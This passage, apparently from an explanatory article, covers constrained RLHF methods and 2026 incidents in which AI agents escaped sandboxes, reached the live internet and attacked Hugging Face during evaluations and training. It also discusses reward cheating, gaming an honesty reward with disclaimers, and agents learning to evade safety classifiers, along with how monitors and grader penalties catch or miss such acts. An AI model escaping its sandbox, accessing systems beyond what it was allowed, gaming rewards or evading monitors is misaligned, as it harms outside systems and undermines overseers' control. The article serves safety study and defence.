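An average measured on a few hundred answers may differ from the true average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this with HC-RLHF, which follows the Seldonian framework that Philip Thomas and others introduced in 2019. The method has three steps:

1. It divides the data into two parts.
2. It trains a candidate model using the first part.
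3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour that holds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

The option of returning nothing is valuable, because Safe RLHF always produces a model, however weak the evidence that it is safe. But confidence in an average does nothing about compensation. Suppose half of a model's answers cost −10 and half cost 5, so the standard deviation is 7.5. With n test answers that match these proportions, an approximate 95% upper bound on the average cost is

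−2.5 + 1.645 × 7.5 / √n

With 20 answers, the bound is 0.26, so the model fails. With 100 answers, the bound is −1.27, so the model passes even though half of its answers are harmful, and more data only makes this wrong conclusion more certain.

Developers can avoid this by testing the probability of harm instead. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives the example of requiring that this probability be at most 5%, a requirement that Seldonian methods also allow. The model above would fail that test because each harmful answer counts, whatever the others score. The same paper notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify only the solution it returns and can't regulate a model that another algorithm has trained.

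*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another 2026 method, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs through a *dominance* condition. In the standard form of dominance, a model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost. Very safe answers therefore can't offset harmful ones, but the result is only as safe as the reference.

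Other successors change how developers trade reward against cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that handle images as well as text, and still adjusts its multiplier using a moving average of cost, so high reward can still offset high cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. The inference-time paper's method, LARA, leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

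### A limit on a score

All these methods that rely on a cost model limit its *score*, so they can prevent only the harm that the model detects. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.83% of test answers correctly. If it were equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers, a rule that blocked every answer with a positive score would still let through about 14 of every 100 harmful answers. The accuracy of the separate cost models dropped from 95.62% in the first round to 84.54% in the second, when the data began to include red-team prompts, which may have been harder to classify.

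The labels are also uncertain. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 66.53% of the time, though this was higher than the 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

Training can make a cost model's errors matter more. The language model learns to produce answers with high rewards and low costs, and a harmful answer can meet both conditions if the cost model misjudges it as safe. RLHF therefore usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which Peng and colleagues say helps prevent over-optimisation of an inaccurate reward model. Retraining the cost model on new answers, as Dai and colleagues did, should also help.

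RePO's results show why an independent check matters. The cost model used to train RePO rated 96.08% of its answers safe, while GPT-4 rated only 72.03% safe. These percentages aren't directly comparable because GPT-4 mostly judged different prompts. But their safety rankings also differed on Alpaca-7B, where the cost model placed Safe RLHF above SACPO and GPT-4 placed it below.

A filter would have the same weakness if it relied on the same score. Projection is also difficult with text because, as Peng and colleagues point out, it would mean searching an enormous space of possible answers using a cost function with no explicit formula. Dai and colleagues do recommend adding checks before and after the model answers.

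### When exploration reaches real systems

When a language model just writes text, a harmful answer during training usually reaches only a cost model or a paid reviewer, so safety during training matters less, as it does for a robot in a simulator. But developers now also train language models as *agents* that run code and use other tools over many steps. These agents normally work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. If the isolation fails, their actions can affect other people's systems.

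Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in 2026 in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during third-party evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute reported a fourth incident that year, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents occurred in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress.

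In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI separately reported that its models had accessed the public internet in evaluations run by outside organisations.

These were evaluations, so they tested what the models had already learned. In September, an OpenAI model reached the live internet during a training run, which was closer to unsafe exploration. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

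Both companies paused some of their work:

| Company and period | What it paused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks | Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained paused |
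| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Both resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) details the first pause, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* gives the length of the second. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

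### Limits in the environment and penalties in the grader

Developers can restrict what an agent is able to do, or they can change the *grader*, the program or model that scores its work. A sandbox without internet access is meant as a hard constraint, since no score gives the agent a connection. A grader that subtracts points for misconduct applies a soft penalty after the agent has acted. The companies' documents describe both:

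| Measure | Where it acts | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access | Environment | The isolation has a gap |
| Anthropic uses a classifier to block attempted escapes before they run | Environment | The classifier misses an attempt |
| OpenAI's monitoring alerts staff, who can pause a run | Environment | The damage happens before they respond |
| OpenAI recommends graders that penalise exploits | Reward | The grader misses an exploit, or the penalty is too small |
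| Anthropic repairs or removes tasks that reward cheating | Reward | Reviewers overlook a faulty task |

Anthropic's classifier is a safety filter in the sense used for robots, and it also ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitoring can shorten a violation but can't prevent its first step. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

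The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the company's advice on graders. A penalty in the grader works only if the grader detects the misconduct. Suppose an agent can't solve a task honestly, so honest work earns 0. Cheating earns 1 point if the grader misses it and loses P points if the grader catches it. If the grader catches a fraction q of attempts, cheating doesn't pay as long as

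P > (1 − q) / q

If the grader catches 50% of cheating, any penalty above 1 is enough to deter it, but if the grader catches only 5%, the penalty has to exceed 19. If the grader catches some methods of cheating less often than others, the agent also has an incentive to switch to those. Anthropic saw a milder version of this problem when a model added excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty.

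Penalising an agent whenever a filter overrides it, as is sometimes advised, is riskier with a more capable agent and an imperfect classifier, because the penalty could teach the agent to avoid detection instead of proposing safe actions. Anthropic modified its classifier for training environments so that it would not encourage evasion. Ending a task early can also act as a penalty, because the agent loses any reward it could still have earned. Developers could avoid this by leaving interrupted runs out of the training data.

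Faulty rewards may also make agents more likely to test the limits of their environment. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating or were vulnerable to it. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. That comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change, though it comes from one company's simulations. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause of the real incidents.

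The hard limits can fail too. Before OpenAI resumed training in October, its test agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes. OpenAI had these flaws repaired, but such tests can't rule out others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) therefore says the company should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though the company says it will be difficult to match the rigour of those industries.

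OpenAI says it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. As models gain broader access, it gives more weight to their learned behaviour and to controls on the systems around them. This is almost the reverse of Kushwaha and Biron's compromise, which suits a simulator that can't affect anything outside it. The September incident showed that a sandbox may not prevent such outside effects.
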